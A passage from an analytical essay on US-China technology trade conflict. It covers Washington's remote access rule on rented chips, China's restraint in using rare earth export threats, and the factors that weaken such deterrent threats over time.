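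The two rules also differ in how their value changes over time. The affiliates rule probably loses value the longer it stays suspended, because blacklisted companies can use that time to reorganise their holdings. The remote access rule was gaining value as Chinese companies came to rely more on rented chips. Washington acted on the remote access rule first, as the model predicts for a control whose value is rising and where the consequences of acting are uncertain.

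Minor measures also fit the pattern. Washington shelved bans on Chinese routers and buses, which mattered less to the administration than control over a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power. The unpublished Entity List additions are harder to explain, because many of the companies worked on advanced chips or AI models, so listing them should have been valuable. Either officials valued the listings less than outsiders did, or the officials in charge were unusually cautious. Reuters' reporting on Kessler supports the second explanation, as does the fact that BIS did not write the remote access rule by itself.

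The threat therefore appears to deter some measures well and others poorly. It probably also delayed the remote access rule, since the administration was reluctant to provoke China for most of the truce and BIS acted ten months after the House did. Slow rule-making could account for part of that delay. China's threat might also have softened the rule's terms, but no official has said so.

### Why China held back

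China's restraint could reflect weakness, since it wanted American tariff cuts and Xi needed calm at home. On 24 November China began investigating a fourth Politburo member in the current purge, The Straits Times reported. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser now at Brookings, told the New York Times that the Chinese "would like to prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can". If Camba is right that each use of rare earth leverage reduces it, Beijing also had less to gain from another cut-off than in 2025.

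Zhou Mi, the trade researcher, described the same behaviour as patience and said that China still had "many options". China lost little by waiting, because the rule would not bind existing data centre services until 17 February 2027. Retaliating in November would have exposed China to the full harm of a new conflict before it knew how much harm the rule would do. MOFCOM has also had time to improve its own threat. Teer notes that when MOFCOM suspended the October rules in 2025, it said it would use the time to study and refine its plans.

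Beijing may also be saving the threat for something more important, as Zhao Minghao's remark about a "re-escalation switch" implies. New limits on chipmaking tools would be an obvious case, given China's campaign against the MATCH Act, and a crisis over Taiwan would be a larger one. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) examines whether supply chain chokepoints can deter a war there, with ASML's lithography machines as its leading example. If Beijing expects to need rare earth leverage in such a crisis, it has reason not to use it over rented chips, which would give Washington another reason to build refineries.

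The coming months should help distinguish these explanations. If BIS enforces the rule strictly after 17 February and China still does nothing, weakness becomes a more likely explanation. Retaliation soon after strict enforcement would support Zhou's account. If China tolerates the rule but reacts sharply to a new control on tools, it was probably saving the threat.

Patience best explains China's conduct in November, because China had good reason to wait whether its position was strong or weak. It may also have already begun retaliating by slowing licensing, which would take weeks to show up in customs data. But quiet retaliation is a weak deterrent, because Washington may not notice it or may blame something else.

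### What weakens the threats

Analysts disagree about how repeated use affects rare earth leverage. Camba argues that each use weakens it, and points to the loans, equity stakes and alliances that followed the shortages of 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had predicted in February of that year that each new round of Chinese restrictions would probably be more damaging and harder to offset. Both can be right, because China moved from restricting gallium and germanium to restricting heavy rare earths, and then batteries and refining equipment. Repeated pressure on one material encourages buyers to find substitutes, but they are unprepared when China restricts something new. China will eventually run out of important new materials to restrict, but Teer's list of Chinese chokepoints also includes niche chemicals, gases and older types of chips.

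Short extensions affect governments and companies differently. In September 2026 *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb*, an article Alternet reprinted from The Conversation, warned that Chinese controls would return automatically and could halt production of everything from smartphones to fighter jets. The deadline passed without a shortage. If that happens every two months, officials may stop taking the deadlines seriously. Manufacturers can't ignore them, because they have to order parts many months ahead. For them the November extension probably was, as Global Rift called it, "a reminder of who holds the switch". Each short extension gives them another reason to pay for a supplier outside China, which makes future Chinese retaliation less damaging.

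Uncertain enforcement is a problem for both governments. It may be as hard for BIS to learn who rents chips in Malaysia as it would have been for China to trace rare earths under Notice 61. China's licensing system also makes it uncertain whether US restraint will keep supplies flowing. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that a deterrent threat needs an implied promise that the harm will not come if the opponent holds back. Washington held back on many measures during the truce, but the United States still received fewer magnets than before and very little yttrium.

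In the model, p should include only the extra risk that a new control creates. The starting case has a 40 percent chance of retaliation. If there was already a 20 percent chance that China would cut supplies whatever Washington did, the control adds only 20 points of risk. The expected loss is then 16, which is less than the control's value of 20, so Washington issues it. By rationing supplies while Washington was showing restraint, China may have made restraint look less worthwhile.

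Countries harmed by a dispute between two governments may form a coalition with one against the other. Teer wants the United States, Europe and the rest of the G7 to threaten tighter limits on China's access to their markets and chip technology if it restricts supplies further. China would then lose more by retaliating, but allies would have to risk shortages for one another's sake. China has made that cooperation harder by supplying Europe better than the United States.

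The American rule also affects countries outside the dispute, especially Malaysia, where many of the rented chips are. The Wall Street Journal reported that American companies, which have trouble building enough data centres at home, could take over the capacity that Chinese customers give up. This may limit the harm to data centre owners in Malaysia.
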